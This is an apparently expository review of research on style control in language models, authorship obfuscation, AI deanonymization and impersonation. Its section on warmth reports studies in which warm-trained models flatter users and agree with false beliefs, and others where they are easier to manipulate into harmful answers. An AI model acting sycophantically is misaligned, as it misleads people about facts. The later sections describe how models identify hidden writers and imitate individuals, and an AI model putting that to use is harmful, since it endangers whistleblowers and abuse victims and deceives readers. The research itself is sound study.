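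Telling the model not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating four drafts and keeping the best one reduced the error of an 8B Llama model to 0.40, below GPT-4.1's error with a single draft. But each doubling of drafts reduced the error by at most 0.03. In a simpler version of the test, the 8B model returned 13% of the texts unchanged. An unchanged text has no side effects, so a team should count these copies before relying on a low side-effect score.

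Chang and colleagues measured formality with Heylighen and Dewaele's formula, which only counts parts of speech. Some of the unwanted formality may therefore consist of extra nouns that few readers would notice. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Those models may be much better calibrated, but side effects may remain, since larger models barely reduced them in this test.

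*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark that divides each style goal into three levels of detail, points out that a model can follow a broad instruction and still fail at a precise one. For example, a model asked for a polite letter with exactly one apology might get the tone right but the number of apologies wrong.

### Politeness

The evidence on politeness is more favorable. In Zhao and Hawkins's comparison of people and models, each scene gave the speaker's true opinion of a performance, from zero to three hearts. Most scenes also gave the speaker a goal of being informative, kind, or both.

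In a multiple-choice task, the speaker had to combine "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". People who want to be honest and kind about a bad performance often say that it "wasn't terrible", and the better models did too. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.17 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. People's choices varied, whereas a model usually gave the same answer every time. That makes a style setting predictable, but hundreds of customers could receive the same stock phrase.

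When the scene gave no goal, the models had different defaults. GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when its goal was to be informative, while Llama 3.3 70B answered most similarly to how it did when its goal was to be both informative and kind. A company that switches models without changing its prompt may therefore get blunter or softer letters.

In the free-writing task, judges preferred the models' comments most often when the goal was to be informative, choosing them in 72% of comparisons. Judges also compared comments written for the stated goal with comments written for another goal. They picked the matching comment 75% of the time when models had written both and 66% of the time when people had. By that measure, the models produced the requested kind of politeness more reliably than people did.

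The models kept hedging even when the speaker loved the performance, whereas people hedged less. After a three-heart presentation, a friend might say "That was awesome!", while a model might say "That was excellent, and I think it could perhaps be even stronger with a few more examples." A listener could take this as mild criticism. Judges still liked the models' comments. Zhao and Hawkins suspect this is because the judges ignored the scene and picked whichever comment sounded nicer. The judges also saw each comment only once, and an employee who gets hedged praise from the same system every week may like it less.

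All of this was in English. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models reproduce the outward signs of politeness but don't apply its norms reliably across cultures. It cites earlier research showing that systems trained mostly on English tend to fall back on the direct style of English speakers, so the German insurer can't assume that a setting that works in English will work in German.

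### Rudeness and abuse

Rude text has legitimate uses, such as training complaints staff with angry letters or portraying an unpleasant landlord in a novel. Rudeness is disrespectful wording, such as "I trust that even you can manage this." Abuse goes further and includes slurs, threats and attacks on people for belonging to a group. Most developers intend their models to refuse to write threats, but a model that makes the landlord considerate has failed at the task.

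Zhao and Hawkins found that when the task was purely to inform someone about a poor performance, people often chose "It was bad", but models sometimes kept to a gentler phrase. They suggest that this softening comes from training models to be helpful and harmless. Because being frank differs from being rude, the result is only indirect evidence about what a model does when someone asks it to insult a tenant.

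In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) prompted two small Llama models to write polite, neutral or impolite text and had GPT-4o classify the results. The 8B model produced the requested type 57% of the time and the 1B model 49%, where guessing would give about 33%. When the researchers instead raised the probability of words typical of each type, the figures rose to 77% and 79% respectively. Prompting therefore understated how reliably the models could write in all three ways.

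In a separate test, prompts asking for toxic text, which includes abuse, produced it only 0.5% of the time. An and colleagues describe this as avoidance, but they used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions or to refuse them, so the models may have misunderstood the prompt. Chat models do have that training and would probably refuse abuse more often. A team has to test whether its own model also refuses or softens ordinary rudeness, and it should count abuse and rudeness separately. If it combines them as "impolite text", a high refusal rate could mean either that the safety training works or that the model is too polite when asked for ordinary rudeness.

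### Humor and combinations of qualities

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), Labroo, Sheth and colleagues tested three pairs of qualities that should be independent: humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. Three models with 11 to 14 billion weights wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into prose. Each quality had five levels, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible).

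GPT-4.1 compared the five versions of each text two at a time, in both orders, and decided which showed more of the quality. Labroo and colleagues then ranked the versions and calculated how well the ranking matched the levels requested:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

*n* is the number of versions, and *d* is the difference between a version's requested rank and its actual one. If a model orders five levels of humor correctly but swaps levels 1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 2 and *ρ* is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the levels come out in the order 1, 3, 0, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 14 and *ρ* is 0.3, and turning up the humor setting often makes the text less funny.

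Labroo and colleagues tested how well models controlled each quality alone, and again with a level also specified for the quality paired with it. The table gives the average correlations for writing from structured data, where pairing tended to lower them most. "Paired" means that the other quality's level varied at random.

| Quality | Llama 11B, alone | Paired | Gemma 12B, alone | Paired | Qwen 14B, alone | Paired |
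|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Politeness | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Gemma and Qwen controlled humor well when it was the only style requested, but lost some of that control when they also had to be persuasive. Llama lost most of it. The paper's title overstates the problem for the better models, especially in stories, where Qwen's humor score fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. Formality and assertiveness also combined fairly well in stories, where Gemma and Qwen scored at least 0.89 on both.

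Clarity was hard to control even when it was the only attribute being controlled, so a clarity slider would have had little noticeable effect. The models may already write so clearly that they have trouble producing five distinct levels, or the judge may have been unable to tell the levels apart.

These correlations measure whether the versions are in the right order, not how far apart they are. A model that adds one small joke at each level can score a perfect 1, even if the funniest version is barely funny. Putting versions in order is easier than hitting an exact level, which may explain why Qwen's 14B model scored at least 0.87 on every task here with five levels of formality, when formality was the only request, while a Qwen model of the same size missed Cheng and colleagues' numerical targets by 0.25. A product with a few clearly described levels is therefore more likely to work than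 one that lets users type in a number such as 0.37.

The test also did not check whether the jokes changed the facts, so a funny text about a restaurant could get its price range wrong and still score high for humor. Labroo and colleagues tested only prompting, and only small and medium-sized models. Chang and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B suggest that larger models can have trouble with combinations too.

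### The cost of a warm manner

A team that finds its model's politeness too distant might train it to be warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that this can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a false belief. They first released the study in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

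They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content exactly the same. They then trained five models on the rewrites, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, and asked them questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, and the gap depended on what else the user said:

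| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question, with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, with sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract presumably describe particular models under the harder conditions, since the average increase for plain questions was 7.4 points.

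Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their answers were shorter, but this explained little of the gap. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a prompt also reduced accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

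Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the cause may be the training data rather than the warmth. They trained three 8B models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

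| Model | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 9.0 | 5.3 |

Training on the original replies did almost as much damage as training on warm ones, and for DeepSeek it did more. This is a strong objection to blaming the whole loss on warmth, at least for small models. The objection is weaker for Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models, because the same kind of training in a cold style did them little or no harm. Small models may be easier to damage with any training, and the original replies may have been worse training material than GPT-4o's rewrites.

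A prompting test by Shi and colleagues also gives evidence against the claim in their paper's title. Without any further training, an instruction to be warm reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. The same instruction halved Llama 3.1 8B's score on medical reasoning. It raised that model's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it reason. GPT-4o-mini scored best on trivia with a prompt that asked for warmth only where the user expressed emotion. Taken together, the two studies most plausibly show that warmth can reduce accuracy, that careless training can too, and that a warm tone for every message is a bad default.

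Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training dataset that matched tone to task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for false beliefs, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. Training on it mostly preserved the models' abilities better than training on the ShareGPT conversations, but it did not eliminate sycophancy. In a forced-choice test, Llama's rate of declining to agree with the user rose only from 4% to 10%.

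Warmth may also affect safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. However, Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training for warmth makes models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They propose training data that pairs a disagreeable user with an assistant that stays warm and calm. This approach seems sensible for a complaints department, where many users are disagreeable.

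### Testing a style setting before release

Suppose the insurance company wants to give its staff a formality slider with five positions and a switch labeled "friendly". It already has a way to score style, meaning and fluency. It could test the controls as follows:

1. Give the model the description and example letters for each position. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a letter that lands more than one position away from the request or any change to an amount or date.
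2. Collect about 50 realistic starting texts in each language, including slangy, angry and very formal ones. Run each text at every position and with the switch on and off. This gives 500 letters per language.
3. Check reach, order and calibration separately. See whether every position appears from at least 90% of the starting texts, whether a higher position produces a more formal letter, and how far each letter is from its target. Compare the average error with that of a slider stuck in the middle. With positions numbered 1 to 5 and used equally often, a stuck slider has an average error of 1.2.
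4. Look for side effects. When only the formality changes, measure politeness, length and reading difficulty too. Include requests that pull in opposite directions, such as "more formal but easier to read" and "casual but not friendly".
5. Let staff press "more formal" and "less formal" several times in a row on the same letter. Count how often the text overshoots, and check that the facts are still correct after the fifth rewrite.
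6. Ask factual questions about policies with the switch on and off. Some messages should contain a false belief, some should express sadness and some should do both, for example from a widower who wrongly thinks that his late wife's policy covers him. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 83% with the usual statistical standards, the company needs about 370 questions for each setting.
7. If it trained the model to be friendly, train another copy on the same conversations without the friendly rewriting. Otherwise it can't tell whether a loss of accuracy comes from the style or from the training.
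8. If staff may request rude text for training exercises, test mild rudeness and abuse as separate categories. For rudeness, count refusals, softened answers and answers that turn abusive. For abuse, count the answers that should have been refusals.
9. Start with a small group of staff, and keep a neutral setting that they can return to with one click. Repeat the tests after a change to the prompt as well as after a change to the model.

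If the slider's positions are in the right order but poorly calibrated, the company can probably fix it with more examples or fewer positions. If the friendly switch makes answers about coverage less accurate, the company should leave it off for those questions, however much customers like the tone.

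## Rewriting a text to hide who wrote it

Suppose a clerk at the insurance company discovers that managers are rejecting valid claims, and she wants to tell a journalist without losing her job. She could disguise her writing with the formality slider she uses for customer letters, but a man sending her threats could also use it to disguise his. How well the slider hides a writer's identity depends on which writing habits identify the writer and which of those habits the rewrite changes.

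### Habits that give a writer away

Some habits are choices between forms that mean the same thing. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, recalls the case of Jenny Nicholl, a British teenager who disappeared. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard examined choices such as "to u" or "2u" and "isn't" or "aint" in text messages from her phone. He found that the messages fitted the style of her lover, David Hodgson, better than hers. A jury later convicted Hodgson of her murder.

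Function words work differently, because words like "the" and "of" aren't alternatives to each other. Grieve thinks that writers use them at different rates because the writers have slightly different purposes, even in the same situation. A columnist who tells stories about meetings needs "he" and "was" more often, while one who argues about institutions needs more of "the" and "of". Grieve tested the idea on 260 articles by William Hague and Charles Moore, two conservative columnists with similar backgrounds who wrote for the same newspaper. A standard stylometric analysis and an analysis of register both separated the two men and showed nearly the same pattern. Two columnists are a small sample, but the result supports his view that writing habits are partly a matter of register.

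*Progress Through Regression*, a study of French classical theater, found that some very common function words vary between a single playwright's tragedies and comedies, and that the words affected can differ from author to author. An analyst therefore can't make one list of words that stay constant in every register.

People also differ in their punctuation, sentence length, tone and favorite phrases. *I Am No One (2026)*, which presents a method for making texts anonymous, treats the first three, along with vocabulary, as the main parts of a writer's fingerprint.

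### What a formal rewrite removes

The usual method of authorship obfuscation is paraphrasing. Suppose the clerk writes:

"im the only one on the night desk n ive told dave 3 times we cant just bin flood claims!!"

A formal version might be:

"As the only employee on the night desk, I have told Dave three times that we cannot simply discard flood claims."

The rewrite adds the missing apostrophes and removes the "n", the slang and the exclamation marks. But only one person works on the night desk, so Dave can tell who wrote it without stylometry.

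*Voice Under Revision* measured how three commercial models changed the style of 300 personal stories when improving them. Contractions fell by 31% and function words by 8%, while commas rose by 67%. Contractions fell most in transcribed speech and rose slightly in stories that were already fairly formal, so the models made different writers' styles more alike. A program then tried to match each rewrite to its original using letter patterns and word length. It correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. Someone who compared the events in the stories would probably do much better, since the rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning.

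In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained two attribution methods on texts by known writers. One counts patterns of words and letters, and the other, LUAR, is a style embedding. Malik and Awan then checked how often each method picked the right writer for new texts, before and after a small model rewrote them to sound clearer and more professional.

| Texts | Writers | Word and letter patterns, before | After | LUAR, before | After |
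|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81% | 43% | 82% | 15% |
| Work emails | 20 | 94% | 65% | 71% | 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 91% | 81% | 71% | 70% |

The rewriting hid bloggers much better than journalists. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, which remained after the rewrite. Two commercial models had nearly as much effect on the blogs and emails as the small model. Correcting only grammar and spelling removed far less of the evidence of who wrote the text.

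The email results matter most for the clerk, because her employer already has years of her emails and a short list of suspects. The 94% accuracy is somewhat inflated because some emails contained their writers' names. After Malik and Awan removed sign-offs and quoted text, accuracy was 85%. When these emails were rewritten, the method still picked the right person out of 20 about 55% of the time, so rewriting her text could still leave the clerk exposed.

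Both methods were trained only on unaltered texts. An investigator who suspects a note has gone through a writing assistant could rewrite each possible author's known emails in the same way before comparing them with the note. Malik and Awan's figures may therefore overstate how well rewriting protects against someone who expects it.

### Models that recognize writers

Until recently, an investigator needed samples of a suspect's writing to identify who wrote a text, but a language model may already have been trained on such samples. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names, so the model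 can't have just memorized the answers. When the model was also given the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose to 76%.

The risk of being identified varies widely between writers. Fable identified the authors of 69% of Reddit comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by people with no recent activity there. The models were also poor at identifying writers whose names they rated as unfamiliar. But when Fable reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so someone looking for targets could ignore the guesses it was less confident in. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

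Many of the clues were in the content. Fable identified 80% of public reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. For one reviewer at a sustainability journal, its explanation cited British spelling, slightly non-native syntax, the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and a specialist argument about economic growth. A rewrite could change the spelling and syntax, but removing the argument would defeat the purpose of the review.

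Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase the texts to make their writers harder to identify. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 had each identified who wrote about 41% of a smaller set of private reviews, and paraphrasing reduced this to about 15%. On Reddit comments, the better model's rate fell only from 17% to 10%. Paraphrasing affected stories and papers the least. The test did not include Fable, the strongest model, which might have identified more writers.

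Writing in another register by hand may not help a well-known author either. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished column. In her other tests, it identified her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. But she was not trying to disguise herself, and some of the texts contained clues, such as her experience of school debating.

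Piper's friends who had published little were safer, but the model sometimes named other members of their social circle. Such a mistake could lead an employer to dismiss the wrong person. Piper thought the model's explanations were often nonsense. Desai and colleagues found that 96% of the checkable claims in such explanations were true in a sample of peer reviews. But an explanation can include true facts about a writer that were not the reason the model chose her.

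### Personal details and the people at risk

An investigator can also ignore style and look at what people reveal about themselves. Someone who complains about night shifts, a tram strike and the hospital parking lot reveals their likely profession and narrows the list of cities where they might live. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts.

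They then tested whether such details could identify a person. They removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model with web search identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their real names are probably less careful than people in hiding, so the 67% success rate may not apply to whistleblowers, though the low cost probably does. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but few people would have paid one to unmask a stranger on a forum.

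The people who most need to hide are often hiding from someone with power over them:

- A whistleblower's employer may have thousands of her messages and know who attended which meeting.
- A former partner may recognize an abuse victim's favorite phrases as well as the ages of her children. If he finds out where she lives, she could be in physical danger.
- A government that wants to silence dissidents can search many accounts at once and punish people for opinions they expressed years earlier.

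Anonymity also benefits readers, who may otherwise never hear about rejected claims or unsafe equipment. Piper adds that for most of American history, gay people could hardly have written openly about their lives.

Rewriting can give these people some protection, which is much better than none if they would otherwise stay silent. But it can also make them overconfident. The clerk might send a polished note about the night desk that she would have kept to herself if she had thought about who else could have written it. A journalist or lawyer helping her should first ask which facts only she could know. The most identifying fact may also be the strongest evidence, and then no rewording can keep the evidence and still hide who wrote the note.

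### Style buttons and emotional privacy

People can also use rewriting to hide how they feel from, say, an advertiser or employer who might scan messages for signs of anger or distress. In *No Innocence in Styling*, Soumik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting with three open models or the style buttons in Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot interferes with this kind of scanning. They rewrote short texts in four styles and ran several emotion classifiers on the results.

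Their "privacy preservation rate" is the relative drop in a classifier's accuracy:

rate = 1 − (accuracy after rewriting / accuracy before)

If a classifier is right about 80% of the original messages and 40% of the rewritten ones, the rate is 50%. It does not mean that the button protected half of the users. The table gives the rates for Dair-AI, a collection of tweets with emotion labels:

| Style | Apple | Copilot | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
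|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 50% | 54% | 39% | 57% | 55% |
| Friendly | 49% | 52% | 36% | 54% | 52% |
| Rewrite | 30% | 32% | 24% | 49% | 46% |
| Concise | 21% | 22% | 14% | 37% | 37% |

The professional style probably works well because it replaces emotional words, while a concise version can keep "furious" and delete everything around it. Llama's rates were high, but its professional versions preserved less meaning, scoring 0.74 against 0.93 for Copilot's. Small differences between Apple and Copilot mean little, because Soumik and colleagues ran Apple's tool on only a subset of the texts.

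Training the classifiers on rewritten texts as well generally weakened the protection, which suggests that companies that profile people could adapt. The same kind of rewriting also made automatic misinformation detectors less accurate.

A rewrite can hide a writer's emotion without hiding their identity. Suppose a tenant posts, "SO ANGRY!!! The ceiling at 14 Elm Street fell on my daughter's cot AGAIN." A professional version might say, "The ceiling at 14 Elm Street has fallen on my daughter's cot for a second time." The anger is less obvious, but the landlord still knows exactly who is complaining. By contrast, the sentence "I'm furious" reveals the emotion but almost nothing else about the writer.

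A 50% drop in accuracy at recognizing emotions also can't be used to estimate how well the same button would hide a whistleblower's identity. An emotion classifier for these tweets chooses among six labels, and a few words can change its answer. Someone looking for an author can combine spelling, subject matter and personal details from many messages. Writing habits can also last for years after a mood has passed.

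Removing emotion can protect the reader instead of the writer. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (Hasan, Soumik and Shahid, 2026) proposes softening abusive comments before the target sees them. In a test on toxic comments, a classifier detected a different emotion after 57% of formal rewrites and 76% of inspirational ones. Some of these changes may be arbitrary, because the classifier had to assign an emotion even to neutral comments. Softening also risks making threats less obvious to readers who need to recognize them. For example, "Should you contact the police, you will regret it" may be calmer than the original comment, but it is still a threat.

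### Edited drafts that feel personal

Many people edit an AI draft until it sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues studied 81 people doing this with texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts that an AI had written from details they supplied. The researchers compared the texts using LUAR.

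Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style and away from AI writing, but the edited drafts remained much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. Each edited draft also resembled other people's edited drafts more than its editor's unassisted writing. Yet the participants felt the edited drafts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written themselves.

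The measurements may underestimate how personal the edited drafts were. Baumler and colleagues had only two unassisted texts from each person, and those were for different tasks. LUAR may also pick up features that people don't consider part of their style. For example, a bride may care about the jokes in her vows but not the punctuation. The study did not test whether people who know the writer would notice such differences.

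The main implication is that writers can't judge a disguise by how the text feels to them. If people overlook traces of AI in a draft they have just edited, they may also overlook traces of their own style. The clerk might think her formal note sounds nothing like her but still have left in a phrase her manager would recognize.

Editing can also put back clues to the writer's identity. Participants changed American spellings to British ones, added religious language and introduced typos. Their edits moved each draft closer to the editor's own style than to other people's. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs (2026)* similarly concludes that the features that make a paraphrase sound like its author also make the author easier to identify. A writer who edits an AI draft to sound natural could end up with a text that reveals both the use of AI and who edited it.

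Malik and Awan warn of the opposite result, which they call "double erasure". A heavily rewritten text may be hard both to trace to its author and to recognize as AI-assisted. Which result occurs presumably depends on how much the writer adds afterward and on the investigator's methods.

### Harmful uses of the same disguise

One argument against obfuscation is that it destroys evidence of who wrote a text. If Hodgson had run his messages through a writing assistant, Coulthard might have had no "2u" or "aint" to compare. A man who harasses a former colleague from a series of new accounts could make each message look as if a different person wrote it, leaving her unable to show that one person is responsible. Obfuscation also helps a swindler who uses a different name with every victim, because a repeated phrase can connect the complaints.

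One writer can also pose as many, as when a restaurant owner writes 40 reviews in the voices of 40 satisfied customers. Baumler and colleagues' results suggest that this disguise may be imperfect, since AI-assisted texts by different people tend to share a style. But a shared style wouldn't prove that one person wrote all the reviews, because 40 real customers who used the same assistant might sound alike too.

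Undisclosed AI authorship also hides whether a person did the work at all. Desai and colleagues ran a commercial AI detector on 1,559 recent public peer reviews, and it labeled 770 of them AI-generated. Some of these reviewers may have formed their own opinions and had a model write them up, while others may have let the model decide what was wrong with the paper. Desai and colleagues therefore ask separately who supplied a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. An editor who wanted an expert's judgment has much more reason to complain if the ideas came from the model.

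### Telling protection from deception

The clerk and the man who threatens her might use the same tool, so the technique alone doesn't show which use is legitimate. A better test is what the disguise leads readers to believe. The clerk leaves her name off the note but doesn't lie about who she is, which is usually easier to defend than inventing 40 customers, as the restaurant owner does in the reviews.

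That test is not enough, because an anonymous letter falsely accusing a teacher of theft may say nothing untrue about its writer and still be indefensible. An abuse victim who gives a false name and hometown on a support forum deceives her readers, but few of them would object if they knew why. It also matters who would be hurt by identifying the writer and who is hurt by her anonymity. The clerk could lose her job if she were identified, while her anonymity only prevents her managers from punishing her. The letter writer's anonymity prevents the teacher from confronting an accuser.

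It also matters whether anyone can check the claims or hold the writer responsible. Peer reviewers are anonymous to the people they criticize, but the editor knows their names. A newspaper can likewise protect a source by confirming that she works at the company and checking her story against documents before publishing, so readers don't need to know who she is. The harasser has no such arrangement, and his disguise works only while nobody can connect him to what he wrote.

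A company that makes writing assistants can rarely tell whether an accusation is true. If a user asks for a formal version of "my boss is stealing from customers", the software receives only that sentence, which would read the same if the user had invented it.

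## Writing as a particular person

Impersonation requires more than disguising one's own writing with a style button, because the text must also sound like a particular person, sometimes to readers who have known that person for years.

### The Starbuck case

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, within days of their wedding in 2010 and then traveled the world alone. He emailed her family and friends in her name so they would think she was with him. Her sister, Beth Jones, said that for nearly three years they were "living with the illusion that she was alive and happy", the NZ Herald reported.

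The linguists Tim Grant and Jack Grieve analyzed the emails. As Roemling and Grieve (2024) explain in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Debbie used semicolons often and Jamie used few. The disputed emails contained even more semicolons than Debbie's, but their grammatical use matched Jamie's. He had apparently noticed that she liked semicolons and added many, but hadn't noticed how she used them.

Suppose a woman uses semicolons to join complete sentences, as in "The hotel is lovely; we leave on Monday." Her husband uses them, if at all, to separate the items in a list. If he fills his emails with lists, he can match the number of her semicolons without using them the way she does.

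Analysts can also see what they expect to see. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) describe how they tried to reduce this risk by dividing the work and limiting which texts Grieve received. They think such precautions reduce bias but may never remove it.

Starbuck deceived people who loved Debbie, but not the linguists. Studies of AI impersonation also have conflicting results, partly because some test whether an imitation fools software and others test whether it fools people.

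### Imitating product reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models against software. They started with Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. They chose the 100 people whose style varied least between reviews, out of the 2,144 who had written at least six.

The researchers divided six reviews by each person into two sets of three. A model received one set and wrote a new review, in the same style, of a different kind of product. There were two prompts, one with only basic instructions and one that mentioned aspects of style, such as vocabulary and tone, and told the model not to copy sentences. With two sets and two prompts, each model wrote four reviews per person, or 400 in total.

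Gupta and Ishihara compared the reviews using LUAR, the style embedding that Malik and Awan used to identify bloggers. They measured the cosine distance between two embeddings *a* and *b*, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

If embeddings had only two numbers, the cosine distance between (1, 0) and (4, 3) would be 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, and the distance between (1, 0) and (3, 4) would be 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Two real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best, so an imitation passed if its distance from the reviews it imitated was below that threshold.

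| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Across both prompts, Gemini passed in 32.5% of cases, Claude in 2.5% and Grok in 1.5%. For every model except Gemini, the average review was at least as far from its target as two different people's reviews usually are from each other.

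Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's first set with the second to see how much people repeat themselves, and found 58 identical sentences across all 100 people. Gemini copied about 12 times as many, or three to four per review, even when told not to. Some were stock phrases, such as "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great." Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. For example, it turned one person's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part."

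An investigator who had the old reviews could find the copied sentences with a simple search, but someone who saw only the new review would have no way to notice the copying.

People with a consistent style were easier to imitate. The more a person's reviews varied, the further the imitations were from them, with a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. Only DeepSeek showed no statistically significant link. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Part of the effect of consistency may come from the measurement itself, because if someone's real reviews differ widely, even an excellent imitation has to be far from some of them.

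Choosing such consistent people probably made the task easier than imitating an average reviewer. But Gupta and Ishihara ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models have since replaced all six. The 32.5% shows what simple prompts could do then, and the current figure may be quite different.

### Imitating emails, text messages and tweets

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) gave an older model, GPT-4o, samples of one person's writing and had it rewrite somebody else's text to match. The samples came from emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60. The four prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best.

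Zeng and Nini then ran six authorship verification methods on the results. Three were statistical, including one that finds nine-character sequences that two texts share and one that models how a person combines function words. The other three, including LUAR, were neural networks. Each method compared the evidence that the supposed author wrote the text with the evidence that someone else did.

The methods mostly rejected the imitations, whichever prompt GPT-4o had received. The elaborate prompts did not consistently work better than the single-sentence prompt. The weakest method, a neural network called AdHominem, often gave no clear result. Overall, the methods rejected tweets with the most confidence and emails with the least, although the one based on function words did about equally well on all three kinds of text.

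Some methods rejected imitations more reliably than real texts by the wrong person. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 1.69 times as high for imitations as for real emails by other people. Two of the statistical methods did slightly worse on imitations than on real texts, and occasionally accepted imitations as genuine.

Zeng and Nini's explanation is that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. One of their measures was the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Take this invented message:

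"I'll ring you later. I'll ring mum later too."

It has nine words but only six different ones, so the ratio is 0.67. An imitation might be:

"I'll ring you later. Mum gets a call tonight."

All nine words are different, so the ratio is 1. The second message is arguably better written, but it sounds less like someone who says "ring" and "later" all the time. In all three kinds of text, GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the real person's writing.

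This fits Gupta and Ishihara's results, in which most models also reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did. The sentences Gemini copied contained the reviewers' favorite phrases, which probably helped its score.

The rejections may have another cause. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar network, STAR, partly recognize AI writing, whoever it is supposed to imitate. If so, a rejection could mean that a machine wrote the text, not that the supposed sender didn't send it. In a case like Starbuck's, a woman who really is alive and happy might use a writing assistant for her emails home, and the software could wrongly attribute them to an impostor.

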